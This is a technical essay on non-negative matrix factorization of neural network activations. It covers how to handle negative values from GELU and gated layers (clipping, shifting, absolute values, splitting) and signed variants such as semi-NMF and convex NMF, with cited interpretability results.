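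It is possible to write a better rule. Moving the negative terms from the numerator of the multiplier to the denominator, with their signs reversed, gives

hₛ ← hₛ × [Σ₊ Wᵢₛ vᵢ/yᵢ] / [Σᵢ Wᵢₛ + Σ₋ Wᵢₛ |vᵢ|/yᵢ],

where Σ₊ runs over the neurons with positive activations and Σ₋ over those with negative ones. This rule keeps the coefficients non-negative and never raises the objective. (For the negative terms, the proof replaces the logarithm with its tangent line, which lies above it.) But a dependable way downhill is of little use when the objective has no bottom.

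### Squared error on signed data

Squared error has no logarithm, so it remains defined for negative data and cannot fall below zero. Lee and Seung's multiplicative rules for it can still break, as Green and Bailey point out. For v = (4, −0.17) and the same features and starting point as before, the ratio of WᵀV to WᵀWH gives

h = (3.83/3, −0.17/2) ≈ (1.28, −0.085).

The update rule causes this problem, not the objective. Neither HALS, which sets negative results to zero, nor non-negative least squares has it.

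No algorithm can make a non-negative WH match a negative entry, though. The closest WH can come is zero, so an activation of −0.17 leaves a squared error of at least about 0.03, and an activation of −5 leaves at least 25. In a GELU or SiLU layer without a gate, this error is small for each entry. In a SwiGLU layer, it may be a large part of the total error, and the factorization will lose whatever the negative activations represented.

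### By-product or information

How much that loss matters depends on whether the negative values are noise. In Green and Bailey's astronomical data, the true signal is never negative, but measurement noise pushes some readings below zero. A network's activations contain no such noise, and if an activation is −0.17, the next matrix multiplies exactly that number.

Kong and colleagues note that researchers adopted GELU and SiLU mainly because they make training easier, which suggests that the negative values could be a by-product. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about gates in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*. In their analysis, gates mainly speed up training and do little to narrow the gap between performance on training data and on new data. But a trained network can still use the negative values, even if the function was chosen for another reason.

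Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, generated descriptions for all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because the model is gated, they collected the texts with the most positive and the most negative activations separately and described each set. The two descriptions of a neuron were often related. One neuron was most negative in text about places such as Portland and Puget Sound, and most positive near phrases such as "east coast". Both ends of its range seem to carry geographical information, but NMF could represent only one of them.

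These descriptions concern when a neuron is active. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) also examine what a neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in OLMo-7B promotes the token "when" if its activation is negative. This happens when the residual stream does not yet point towards "when" but does point towards other words about time. If it points towards neither, the activation is positive and the neuron suppresses "when". They picked their examples from the last layers because they expected them to be easy to interpret, so this neuron may not be typical.

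The sign of a gated activation also doesn't reveal the signs of its two factors, because a positive product can come from two positive factors or two negative ones. *GLUScope* separates the four combinations of signs. For another neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, whose output vector promotes "again", it shows the following pattern.

| Gate input | Other input | Activation | Typical context |
|---|---|---|---|
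| positive | positive | up to 3.48 | no clear pattern |
| positive | negative | down to −5.12 | next word is "meanwhile", "instead" or similar |
| negative | negative | up to 1.58 | "again" is a plausible next word |
| negative | positive | negative | no clear pattern |

The second combination accounts for 67.7% of the tokens and the third for 17.3%. The activations that are easiest to interpret depend on SiLU's small dip below zero, but they are positive, so in an activation matrix they would look the same as the unexplained positive values in the first row of the table. Even the non-negative entries of a gated layer can therefore mix two different uses of a neuron. In this case, a list of the neuron's strongest activations would have missed the use that is easier to interpret.

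Transcoders are sparse networks that learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) reports a finding by Shabalin and Piotrowski that many of a transcoder's features each match just one side, positive or negative, of one gated neuron. This also suggests that the two sides of a neuron work as separate features.

### What happens when the negative values are gone

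Kong and colleagues tested the causal role of negative values in three gated models. In each layer, they selected the 1% of neurons whose pre-activations (the inputs to the activation function) deviated most from a bell curve, and set only those neurons' negative pre-activations to zero. They then gave the models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often the model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical one. Guessing would score 50%.

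| Grammar test (TSE), % correct | Unchanged | Top 1% | Random 1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 55.2 | 84.1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 84.6 | 54.6 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 84.8 | 78.6 | 84.7 |

As a second control, Kong and colleagues removed the negative pre-activations of the most bell-shaped neurons until the model predicted ordinary text as badly as it did after the first intervention. This took 20% of the neurons in Qwen3, 40% in Llama and 50% in Mistral. Llama and Mistral then scored 85.9% and 87.2% on the grammar test, slightly better than the unchanged models, and Qwen3 scored 82.4%, slightly worse. On eight tests of other abilities, however, the second control raised Llama's error rate by an average of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the first intervention.

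The positive values still matter more, since zeroing the positive side of the same neurons did more harm than zeroing the negative side. But reversing the sign of the negative outputs in the top 2% of neurons was worse than either, and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.5 to 2,277. Some of the extra harm is expected, because reversing a value moves it twice as far as zeroing it.

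In gated models, the intervention acts on the gate, and a gate value of zero makes the whole activation zero, whether it was positive or negative. These results therefore do not directly measure the harm from losing the negative entries of V. Pythia has no gate, so there the intervention is equivalent to replacing negative activations with zeros. Kong and colleagues applied the intervention to 5% of the neurons in Pythia 1.4B at successive stages of training. The harm to grammar grew as the pre-activations of these neurons moved further from a bell curve, while the controls showed little or no such relationship.

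One Pythia neuron shows how setting negative activations to zero can lose information. The neuron separates tokens with similar input vectors, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten most widely separated pairs, both pre-activations were negative. GELU maps the more negative pre-activation to almost zero and the other to a value clearly below zero. If both outputs were set to zero, the neuron would no longer distinguish the two tokens.

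Small negative values can also matter collectively, even when none of them represents a concept. When its gate is slightly negative, a neuron that normally strengthens the direction it reads weakens it instead. *Closed Gates Leak* adds up this reversal over many neurons and concludes that neurons with aligned input and output vectors weaken what they read. These neurons are common in the early and middle layers, and their gates are rarely positive. A factorization that ignored the negative values would miss this effect, though it might not lose any feature that a person could name.

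### The arbitrary sign of a gated neuron

In a gated layer, the sign of an activation is partly a matter of convention. A neuron adds

SiLU(gᵢ · r) × (kᵢ · r) × pᵢ

to the residual stream. Reversing both kᵢ and pᵢ leaves this product unchanged, as Gerstner and Schütze note, so the network behaves exactly as before. But the neuron's activation changes sign on every token, and so does its row of V. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, which gives 2¹⁴³³⁶ versions of the activation matrix for the same behaviour. (Neurons without a gate don't have this freedom, because reversing the input to GELU does more than reverse its output.)

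The "again" neuron appears in both of Gerstner and Schütze's papers, with opposite signs. In the 2025 paper, its output vector points away from "again", and its activation is negative where "again" is a plausible next word. In *GLUScope*, the vector points towards "again", and the activation in those contexts is positive. Both descriptions are correct, but a researcher who kept only the positive activations would keep the "again" contexts under *GLUScope*'s convention and the "meanwhile" contexts under the 2025 paper's.

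## Turning signed activations into non-negative data

The KL objective does not work on negative entries, so one way to keep it is to make the table non-negative before factoring it. Green and Bailey list four methods for doing this, all available in the R package NMF. I compare the methods on the activations (4, −0.17, 0), which come from a neuron that fires strongly, one at the bottom of GELU's dip, and a silent one.

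| Repair | Result | What the table loses |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping (negative values become zero) | (4, 0, 0) | the difference between −0.17 and 0 |
| Shifting (add 0.17 to every entry) | (4.17, 0, 0.17) | most of its zeros |
| Absolute values (drop the minus signs) | (4, 0.17, 0) | the direction of the second neuron's effect |
| Splitting (list positive and negative parts separately) | (4, 0, 0) and (0, 0.17, 0) | nothing |

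### Clipping language and code models

Ecco, an open-source library for examining transformer language models, clips negative activations to zero before running NMF. According to a comment in the code, GPT-2's GELU neurons produce small negative values. The table has a row for each neuron in every layer and a column for each token of the text. The default is 10 features, and the documentation mentions 32 for distilgpt2, a small model with more than 18,000 MLP neurons. Ecco plots each feature's coefficients over the tokens as a small line graph. The code minimises squared error, scikit-learn's default loss, rather than the KL divergence.

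In *TASTY*, Moudgalya, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023) used this method on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two language models for code that they had trained further to predict how a program's running time grows with the size of its input. With three features, the method separated a "hello world" program in Java into the markers at its start and end, the white space, and the main body of the functions. With eight, it found features for access modifiers such as "public", identifier names, parentheses and individual functions. GraphCodeBERT had a feature for "for" loops in a C++ sample and another in a Python sample.

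Clipped tables therefore still contain readable structure. But Moudgalya and colleagues named the features by looking at pictures of short programs, and did not test whether changing a feature changed the model's prediction. They also warn that different runs can give dissimilar features. Ecco's code fixes the random seed, so a user who reruns it on the same text won't see this variation.

### What clipping removes

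Clipping (4, −0.17) to (4, 0) removes 0.2% of the vector's squared length. Clipping (4, −3), which could come from a gated layer, removes 36%. Small values also add up: 8,000 neurons at −0.1 have the same combined squared length as five neurons at 4. If the neurons' output vectors were equally long and pointed in unrelated directions, clipping would remove about the same share of squared length from the layer's output as from the activation vector.

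Some of this loss may be harmless. A neuron that stays near −0.1 on almost every token adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream each time, so the researcher can add that vector back as a constant. If each of the 8,000 neurons averages −0.1 over the tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.03, the constant part has a squared length of 80. The varying part has a squared length of about 7, less than half the 16 contributed by a single neuron with an activation of 4.

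After clipping, the KL objective treats all formerly negative entries alike. The cost of a reconstruction y is just y, whether the activation was −0.17 or −5. The factorization can therefore give a neuron some positive activity on a token where the neuron was strongly negative, and pay no more than it would for a silent neuron. (Some astronomers instead give negative readings a weight of zero in the fit. For activations this would be worse, because the reconstruction could then take any value there at no cost.)

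Kong and colleagues' work on negative pre-activations comes closest to testing how clipping affects a model's output. Clipping the 2% of neurons in each layer that deviated most from a bell curve doubled the perplexity of Llama and Mistral, and clipping 5% did the same to Qwen. When they clipped 1% of the neurons in four layers of Llama at a time, the first four layers were the most sensitive, with a 20% increase in error on sentences with words such as "any" that need a negative context. Clipping later layers had much weaker effects, and the damage accumulated as they clipped more layers.

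Clipping for NMF differs from this because it affects every neuron in the table and usually leaves the running model unchanged, so the researcher never sees the effect of removing the negative values. A simple test would be to run the model with one layer's activations clipped, with and without the constant vector, and measure the perplexity. This would show how much of the layer's contribution no factorization of the clipped table can capture. Kong and colleagues' results suggest that the loss would be greater for early layers.

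In a gated layer, the values that clipping removes also depend on each neuron's sign, which is arbitrary. A researcher could lose less information by choosing the sign that makes the neuron's larger side positive, but clipping would still remove any information on the negative side.

### Shifting

Adding a constant c to every entry preserves the differences between activations, and the researcher can subtract c from the reconstruction afterwards. The constant must be at least the absolute value of the most negative entry in the table. In a GELU layer, it never needs to exceed about 0.17. In a gated layer, a single entry can determine c, such as the −5.12 that Gerstner and Schütze recorded for one neuron of OLMo-7B.

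Even a small shift can change what the factorization describes. In the invented GELU layer from earlier, 500 neurons had an activation of 1 and 9,500 were at −0.05. After adding 0.17 to every activation, the active neurons sum to 585 and the others to 1,140, so about two-thirds of the token's total comes from neurons that were slightly negative.

Shifting also removes the main difference between KL and squared error. On the original scale, a reconstruction of zero for an activation of 1 has an infinite KL cost. After a shift of 5.12, the same mistake is a reconstruction of 5.12 for a value of 6.12, and costs

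6.12 log(6.12/5.12) − 6.12 + 5.12 ≈ 0.09.

As the constant c added to the activations grows, the KL cost approaches the squared error divided by 2c, so minimizing KL after a large shift is close to minimizing squared error.

Shifting also leaves the table with few zeros. This is a problem because zeros rule out alternative factorizations and let KL algorithms skip most of the table. Shifting also adds the same constant to every token, and this constant may end up spread over several features, like the torso in Donoho and Stodden's stick figures. Barez and colleagues' warning about preprocessing applies especially well to shifting. Shifting each neuron by its own minimum confines the effect of an extreme value to one row, but the table still becomes dense.

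### Negative values as noise

Green and Bailey developed two algorithms that use the negative values without clipping them or factoring a shifted table. To show a flaw in clipping, they simulated 500 noisy spectra, each made of the same two bumps in varying proportions, set the negative readings to zero and fitted two features. Both features stayed above zero where the true signal was zero.

The floor appears because setting negative values to zero gives zero-mean noise a positive average. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the average after clipping is about 0.4σ, and the factorization fits this average. Green and Bailey used squared error, but KL would have the same problem, since the best constant fit is the average under both. Similarly, a gated neuron that swings evenly between positive and negative values would appear weakly active on average after clipping.

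Their first algorithm, Shift-NMF, adds c to both the data and the reconstruction. The constant cancels in the squared error, because (V + c) − (WH + c) = V − WH, so the features still describe the original data. It remains only in the update rule,

Hₛⱼ ← Hₛⱼ × [Σᵢ Wᵢₛ (Vᵢⱼ + c)] / [Σᵢ Wᵢₛ (Yᵢⱼ + c)],

where it keeps the multiplier from becoming negative. A large c brings every multiplier close to 1 and slows the fit. With two and five times the smallest possible shift, the algorithm reached comparable errors but needed more updates.

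Nearly-NMF uses the smallest shift that each update requires. It is in effect Lee and Seung's squared-error rule, except that a coefficient becomes zero if the numerator of its multiplier would be negative. For the activations (4, −0.17) and the features (1, 1) and (0, 1), starting from h = (1, 1), the first update gives about (1.28, 0). The second gives (1.915, 0), which is the best non-negative answer. Zero is always the right value for such a coefficient while W is fixed, but W changes later, so it would be sensible to add the small floor ε here too.

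Green and Bailey prove that neither algorithm raises the squared error. In a larger test, they used Nearly-NMF to fit five features to 130,000 simulated quasar spectra, in which noise had made 11.4% of the readings negative. These features fit 70,000 new spectra almost as well as features learned from noise-free data did. The median difference in misfit was about 0.5, compared with a typical misfit of 4,440.

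These results depend on the assumption that negative readings are noise around a signal that is never negative. Activations fit this assumption poorly, because the network uses its negative values. The noise in the simulations was symmetric, so high and low readings balanced out, whereas GELU's dip below zero has no matching bump above it. Even in Llama's most ordinary neurons, the negative values were not just noise, since removing them in Kong and colleagues' control experiment harmed abilities other than grammar.

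Nearly-NMF could still be better than clipping for activations. Suppose a neuron is at −3 on some token and the reconstruction gives it 1. With clipped data, the squared error is 1. With the original data, it is 16, of which 9 is unavoidable because the reconstruction cannot be negative, so reconstructing 1 instead of 0 adds 7. Fitting the original data therefore more heavily penalizes features that push the neuron in the wrong direction. Non-negative least squares and HALS have the same advantage on signed data.

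The idea can also be adapted to KL, where the constant does not cancel. The loss for an entry becomes d(v + c, y + c), which is defined for every activation down to −c. For a negative activation it is lowest at y = 0, so the objective no longer falls without limit. The multiplicative rules carry over, with (Vᵢⱼ + c)/(Yᵢⱼ + c) in place of Vᵢⱼ/Yᵢⱼ, and they never raise the objective, because the constant acts as an extra feature that is held fixed. The result depends on c. In a GELU layer, c = 0.17 would preserve much of KL's behaviour for large activations. In a gated layer, c would have to be so large that most entries would be fitted roughly as they are under squared error.

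### Absolute values

Taking absolute values preserves the size of every activation and gives the same table whichever sign convention a gated layer uses. But the activation vectors (4, 3) and (4, −3), which are about 74 degrees apart, both become (4, 3), even though the second neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream in the first case and subtracts it in the second.

If the researcher puts (4, 3) back into the model in place of (4, −3), the squared error is 36, four times the error from clipping. Kong and colleagues' sign reversal made the same kind of change by replacing gate outputs with their absolute values, and it was the most damaging of their interventions. Since it left the sizes of the outputs unchanged, the signs must have carried essential information.

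Absolute values make more sense when only the strength of a neuron's involvement matters. *LILA* (Behera, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) looks for neurons that can be deleted from a language model with little harm. It makes the MLP neurons' input weights, rather than their activations, non-negative by either taking absolute values or splitting, then factors the resulting matrix with the multiplicative update rules for squared error.

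One of their scores ranks neurons by how badly NMF reconstructs them, on the theory that a poorly reconstructed neuron is hard to replace. When they used an unconstrained factorization instead, the accuracy of the pruned Llama-2-7B fell from 54.2% to 38.9%, but after some retraining the two pruned models were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Their preferred score compares the singular values of the non-negative table with and without a neuron. It does not use W or H, so we can infer little about NMF from its success.

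### Splitting

Splitting gives each neuron two rows, one for its positive activations and one for the sizes of its negative ones. Write V⁺ and V⁻ for the two halves, so that V = V⁺ − V⁻. Both are non-negative, and NMF factors them together with a shared H:

V⁺ ≈ AH and V⁻ ≈ BH, so V ≈ (A − B)H.

A and B are the top and bottom halves of W. The KL objective is valid throughout. The recombined features A − B can have entries of either sign, while the coefficients stay non-negative. Semi-NMF, which allows negative numbers in W directly, produces factors of the same form. In an early use of splitting, Hoyer put the bright and dark contrast of image patches in separate rows.

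The two methods measure error differently. Suppose a token with concept A has activations (3, 3), a token with concept B has (0, −2), and a token with both has (3, 1). The signed features (3, 3) and (0, −2) fit all three tokens exactly. After splitting, the token with both concepts is (3, 1) in the positive half and (0, 0) in the negative half, but the sum of the two features is (3, 3) in the positive half and (0, 2) in the negative half. Recombining the halves gives the correct value for the second neuron, 3 − 2 = 1, but the split objective compares them separately, giving a KL divergence of about 2.9. An exact fit of the split data needs a third feature for the combination of A and B.

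With splitting, features can't cancel each other within a neuron, even though the final features have negative entries. Whether this is a drawback depends on the network. If concepts add and subtract on the same neuron, splitting will create spurious features for their combinations. If the two sides of a neuron serve different purposes, as they seem to in some gated layers, treating them as two neurons is reasonable. Splitting also solves the problem of arbitrary signs, because flipping a gated neuron's sign only swaps its two rows.

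For Llama-3.1-8B, splitting would raise the number of rows from 14,336 to 28,672. This adds less computation than the doubling suggests, because at least half of the entries in the split matrix are zero and the leading KL algorithms can skip them.

Under KL, the small negative values of a GELU layer can be a bigger problem. In the layer with 500 neurons at 1 and 9,500 at −0.05, the negative half contains 49% of the token's total activation but less than 5% of its squared length. A KL fit would therefore give the negative values far more weight than a squared-error fit would, and many features might describe which neurons are mildly negative. Such features could be useful, since one of Pythia's neurons distinguishes "for" from "the" by the difference between two negative values. If they aren't useful, the researcher can multiply the rows of the negative half by a small constant before the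 fit and divide by it afterwards.

Placing the halves side by side instead of stacking them gives a different model. Each token then has two columns that share the same W, so V ≈ W(H⁺ − H⁻), with non-negative features and signed coefficients. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used this version in *Understanding RL Vision* on a network that plays the video game CoinRun. The network's activations were already non-negative, so they instead split the attributions, which estimate how much each activation raised or lowered the network's prediction of success. A feature such as "coin" or "buzzsaw" could then have a positive attribution in one place and a negative one in another. They found attributions more effective than activations for picking out important features when the number of features was small.

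They also tested the features by editing the network's weights so that later layers could no longer use a chosen feature. Without the buzzsaw feature, the network lost to buzzsaws in 12.76% of 10,000 levels, up from 0.37%, and its other failures hardly changed. The edited network could still partly detect buzzsaws, since the unedited one lost 32.2% of levels when they were invisible. This is good causal evidence that the feature matters, but weaker evidence for factorization, because each feature consisted almost entirely of one channel and the edit was close to switching that channel off.

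### Factoring a quantity that cannot be negative

A researcher can also leave the activations alone and factor something that is non-negative by definition, as Watanabe and colleagues did with the sizes of intervention effects. Matena and Raffel (2023), in *NPEFF*, use Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to small changes in its parameters. For an input x and parameters θ, the Fisher matrix is

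F(x) = E[g gᵀ], with g = ∇ log p(y|x),

where the average runs over the labels y, weighted by the model's own probabilities. The vector g contains the slope of the label's log-probability with respect to each parameter. If δ is a small change to the parameters, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½ δᵀF(x)δ. This can't be negative, whatever δ is.

Suppose a model has two parameters and two equally likely labels, with log-probability gradients of (2, −1) for one label and (−2, 1) for the other. The Fisher matrix has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and −2 off the diagonal. The diagonal entries are averages of squares, so they are never negative. One version of the method keeps only the diagonal for each example, puts these diagonals in the columns of a matrix with one row per parameter, and applies ordinary NMF to it.

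Keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix F loses the signs, much as taking absolute values does. For the change δ = (1, 2), the full matrix gives δᵀFδ = 0 because the effects of the two parameters cancel, while the diagonal gives 8. A second version therefore approximates each example's full matrix as a sum of matrices of the form hhᵀ with non-negative coefficients. The entries of h can be negative, but each component contributes a non-negative multiple of (hᵀδ)² to δᵀFδ, so the components cannot cancel each other. Both versions minimise squared error. The KL divergence enters only because, for small δ, ½δᵀFδ approximates the KL divergence between the model's output distributions before and after the change.

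With the diagonal version, Matena and Raffel found components in an image classifier for yellow vehicles and for various striped animals. A later edition of the paper applies the second version to a language model with 360 million parameters. Human judges looked at the examples with the highest coefficients for each component. They saw a common theme in 78% of the components for classifying questions by topic and 90% for trivia questions, compared with 3% and 1% for groups of random examples.

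Matena and Raffel tested whether the components affected the model by changing its parameters in the direction of one component at a time. Across four tasks, the predictions for that component's top examples changed 12 to 45 times as much as those for random examples. The effect was specific to the component, since the top examples were not more sensitive to parameter changes in general.

Depending on the task, 23% to 69% of the components had the same prediction for all 16 of their top examples, compared with 2% to 10% of the SAE features. This comparison favours the components because Fisher information is calculated from the predictions, whereas activations also contain information that the model does not use for the task. The components identify groups of examples that depend on the same parameters, but unlike NMF on activations, they don't show which neurons fire together or on which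 token.

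## Factorizations that accept signed data

A researcher can also leave the signed table unchanged and let W have negative entries. H stays non-negative, so a token can contain more or less of a feature but never a negative amount. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, named this method semi-NMF and motivated it with k-means clustering, which assigns each data point to the nearest of k averages. Like the vector quantization of Lee and Seung's faces, k-means is a factorization in which each column of H has a single 1, marking the token's cluster. The columns of W are the averages, which can have negative entries when the data is signed. Semi-NMF allows any non-negative numbers in H, so a token can belong to several clusters in different amounts.

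### The two steps

Semi-NMF minimises the squared error ‖V − WH‖² by alternating between W and H. With H fixed, nothing restricts W, so the best W is the ordinary least-squares solution:

W = VHᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹.

The matrix to invert is only k × k. The step for H is multiplicative. For any matrix M, let M⁺ contain its positive entries and M⁻ the sizes of its negative ones, with zeros elsewhere, so that M = M⁺ − M⁻. The rule is

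Hₛⱼ ← Hₛⱼ × √( [(WᵀV)⁺ + (WᵀW)⁻H]ₛⱼ / [(WᵀV)⁻ + (WᵀW)⁺H]ₛⱼ ).

All four terms under the root are non-negative, whatever the signs in V and W, so H cannot become negative. Lee and Seung's squared-error rule can make H negative on signed data. The square-root rule also moves each coefficient in the right direction, because the numerator minus the denominator is the matching entry of Wᵀ(V − WH), which is positive exactly when raising the coefficient would reduce the error.

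The square root comes from the proof that the error never rises, which, like Lee and Seung's, uses an auxiliary function. Ding and colleagues bound the terms that push a coefficient down by squares and the terms that push it up by logarithms. Setting the slope of the bound to zero gives an equation for the square of the new coefficient. If V and W are non-negative, the multiplier is the square root of Lee and Seung's, so semi-NMF takes smaller steps on the same data.

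Ding and colleagues start from a k-means solution and add 0.2 to all the coefficients, which keeps them from getting stuck at zero. Their algorithm guarantees only a local optimum.

### Inhibition as a feature

Take the two neurons from before, with activations (3, 3) on a token with concept A and (3, 1) on a token with A and B. Suppose the current coefficients are (1, 0) for the first token and (1, 1) for the second. The least-squares step then gives the features

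(3, 3) and (0, −2).

The second feature is the difference between the two tokens, and it directly represents B's effect of lowering the second neuron by 2. None of the NMF solutions had a separate feature for B.

To see the step for H at work, keep these features and start the second token from h = (1, 0.5). The reconstruction is (3, 2), with a squared error of 1. The products of the features with the activations (3, 1) are 12 and −2. The products of the features with one another are 18 and 4 on the diagonal of WᵀW and −6 off it. The update gives

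h₁ = 1 × √[(12 + 6 × 0.5) / (18 × 1)] ≈ 0.91

h₂ = 0.5 × √[(6 × 1) / (2 + 4 × 0.5)] ≈ 0.61.

The squared error falls to 0.33, and further updates approach the exact answer, (1, 1). The product of −2 would have caused a problem in an ordinary multiplicative rule, but this rule adds its absolute value, 2, to the denominator.

### What the free signs cost

Factorizations that accept signed data give up the KL objective and its Poisson interpretation. Squared error assumes Gaussian noise, which can produce negative values, but that is no longer a problem because the data can be negative too. With squared error, however, a few very large activations can again dominate the fit.

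Allowing negative weights also changes what additivity means. The coefficients are still non-negative, so features are only added, and Shafran and colleagues, who apply semi-NMF to the MLP activations of language models, call the result parts-based for this reason. But features can now cancel at individual neurons. The second neuron's activation of 1 is the sum of 3 from one feature and −2 from another. A neuron with zero activation could even have large weights in several active features that happen to balance. An exact NMF rules out such cancellation, which is much of the reason it tends towards small, local parts.

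In fact the constraint on H excludes very little by itself. Take the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Adding the same amount of all three to any recipe changes nothing, since they sum to zero, so the researcher can always add enough to make every coefficient non-negative. The activations (4, −3), for example, are

7 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1) + 3 × (−1, −1).

The same trick works for any number of neurons. Adding one feature, equal to minus the sum of the others, turns the best factorization with k features and no sign constraints into a valid semi-NMF with the same error. On a small example with two features, Ding and colleagues report an error of 0.27940 for the unconstrained optimum and 0.27944 for semi-NMF. They present this as an advantage, since requiring non-negative coefficients barely reduces accuracy. It also means that a good fit is very weak evidence that the data are made of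 additive features.

Semi-NMF also does not depend on the choice of neuron axes. If a researcher rotated the activation space and rotated W to match, the error would stay the same, and so would WᵀV and WᵀW, the only quantities that the update for H uses. The method therefore works just as well on the residual stream, and flipping the arbitrary sign of a gated neuron only flips the sign of its row in W. But nothing in the method favors features that involve few neurons. Shafran and colleagues add that preference by keeping only the largest entries in each column of W, by absolute value, and setting the rest to zero.

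Factorizing signed data directly is still probably better than forcing it to be non-negative. Ding and colleagues shifted a data set called Wave to make it non-negative and measured how accurately the coefficients sorted the data points into their known classes. Accuracy fell from 59.0% to 50.3%, about the level of k-means on the original data.

### Which features are the true ones

Plain semi-NMF with two or more features is never identifiable, however good the data. Adding t times the second row of H to the first keeps H non-negative for any positive t. Subtracting t times the first feature from the second then restores the product, and W is allowed to take whatever values result. In the example, t = 1 gives the features

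(3, 3) and (−3, −5),

with coefficients of (1, 0) and (2, 1). The fit is still exact, but the second feature now looks like something that suppresses both neurons. NMF would have stopped this as soon as an entry of W turned negative. Separability of H, where every feature has a token to itself, is no help here, because the algorithm is free to choose a different H.

Recovering the true factors therefore takes some further preference among exact fits. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, prove a result for one such preference. Their model is a network with a linear encoder and decoder, each with a constant term, and non-negative codes. It must reproduce the data exactly, and among the solutions that do, it minimises

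(average squared size of the codes) + λ × (squared size of the encoder and decoder weights).

Mixing the second code into the first, as above, now usually incurs a penalty. Dorrell and colleagues call the problem a form of semi-NMF and give what they believe is the first necessary and sufficient condition for it. Earlier results, such as Donoho and Stodden's for NMF, gave only sufficient conditions.

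Suppose the data really are WH plus a constant. Subtract each feature's average from its row of H, and let mₛ be the distance from that average to the feature's nearer extreme. (If the nearer extreme is the maximum, reverse the feature's sign.) Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the coefficients, and define

F = λD(WᵀW)D − λ(WᵀW)⁻¹ − Σ,

where D is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers that make the diagonal entries of F equal to mₛ². The points x with xᵀF⁻¹x = 1 form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid when there are more than two features. The codes recover the true coefficients if and only if two conditions hold:

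- The region spanned by the tokens' centred coefficients (their convex hull) contains the whole ellipse.
- The boundaries meet only along the feature axes, a technical condition.

With two uncorrelated features at right angles, each ranging from −1 to 1 around its average, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. If all four combinations of high and low occur, the tokens span a square that contains the circle, and the method finds the features. If one feature is always at its average when the other is at an extreme, the tokens span a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). The circle extends outside this diamond, and the method mixes the features because mixed codes can be smaller. Codes must be non-negative, so each needs an offset the size of its lowest value, and the diamond ranges over only ±0.71 along axes parallel to its sides, instead of ±1 along the feature axes.

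The ellipse tilts when the features' directions overlap. Dorrell and colleagues show one data set whose features the method recovers when they are at right angles and mixes when they are not, and another where the reverse happens. Whether the method recovers the features therefore depends on their directions as well as on which concepts occur together.

For activations, the theorem is more useful as a guide than as a test. It assumes fewer features than neurons, which rules out superposition, and checking its condition requires the true factors, which the researcher is trying to find. It also recovers each feature only up to a shift and possibly a reversal. For example, a concept present on 90% of tokens would get a code for its absence, since that code requires less activity.

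### Features averaged from the data

Ding and colleagues' second method, convex NMF, puts a constraint back on W. Each feature must be a weighted average of columns of V, so

V ≈ VGH,

where G and H are non-negative and each column of G sums to 1. The data can have either sign, and so can the features, but a feature can never lie outside the range of activations that the network produced. A researcher can read a column of G as a list of the tokens that make up the feature.

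In the example with inhibition, every weighted average of (3, 3) and (3, 1) has 3 as its first entry, so convex NMF cannot produce the feature (0, −2). The closest it can come is one feature for A without B and one for A with B. If B never appears without A, its effect never appears alone in the data, and convex NMF cannot isolate it.

In return, convex NMF's factors tend to be sparse. Across seven data sets, Ding and colleagues found that 49% to 64% of its coefficients were non-zero, compared with 82% to 99.9% for semi-NMF, counting anything below a thousandth of the feature's average as zero. Its features also stay closer to the centres of clusters. However, its fit is worse than semi-NMF's (0.309 against 0.279 on the small example), and its coefficients matched the known classes slightly less well on the two signed data sets.

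The standard algorithm scales badly with the amount of text because its updates use V only through VᵀV, which has a row and a column for every token. For a million tokens, this matrix has a trillion entries.

### Video and image transformers

Kowal and colleagues ruled out NMF for video transformers because GELU produces negative values, and used convex NMF instead. But they factored attention keys, the vectors that each attention head compares with queries to compute its attention weights. Keys come from a linear projection and do not pass through the MLP's activation function, so they would have entries of both signs even in a transformer with ReLU neurons. A method that accepts signed data was therefore the right choice, but because of the linear projection rather than GELU.

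They first group neighbouring positions in space and time with similar keys into "tubelets" and average the keys within each one. This keeps the table small enough for convex NMF. They then factor the tubelets of 30 videos for every head in every layer. (As printed, their formula averages the columns of a table whose rows are the tubelets, which would mean averaging channels. The description of the results as cluster centres suggests that this is a slip in notation.)

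One of the four models, TCOW, tracks objects that disappear behind or inside others. For this model, Kowal and colleagues could check the concepts against labelled regions, using the best-matching concept's average overlap (IoU) with those regions.

| Labelled region | Convex NMF on tubelets | Random crops | TCOW's own output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tracked object | 19.2 | 3.0 | 36.8 |
| Objects in front of it | 69.7 | 31.5 | 76.8 |
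| Containers | 73.8 | 43.3 | 78.2 |

The model's keys therefore contain good outlines of containers and of objects that block the view. The score takes the best match among many concepts, so it is weak evidence of how well a typical concept matches.

Kowal and colleagues also ranked concepts by masking many at a time and measuring the drop in performance, because masking a single concept barely affects a transformer. In a model that classifies actions, they used the ranking to remove the least important third of the attention heads, and accuracy on six kinds of spill rose from 37.1% to 41.4%. These interventions are causal, but they blank out all the activations at the positions a concept covers instead of subtracting the concept's direction. They therefore test whether a region of the video matters in some layer, which is weaker evidence than showing that the network uses the feature. They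 also did not compare convex NMF with semi-NMF or plain k-means, so it is unknown how much the factorization contributed to the results.

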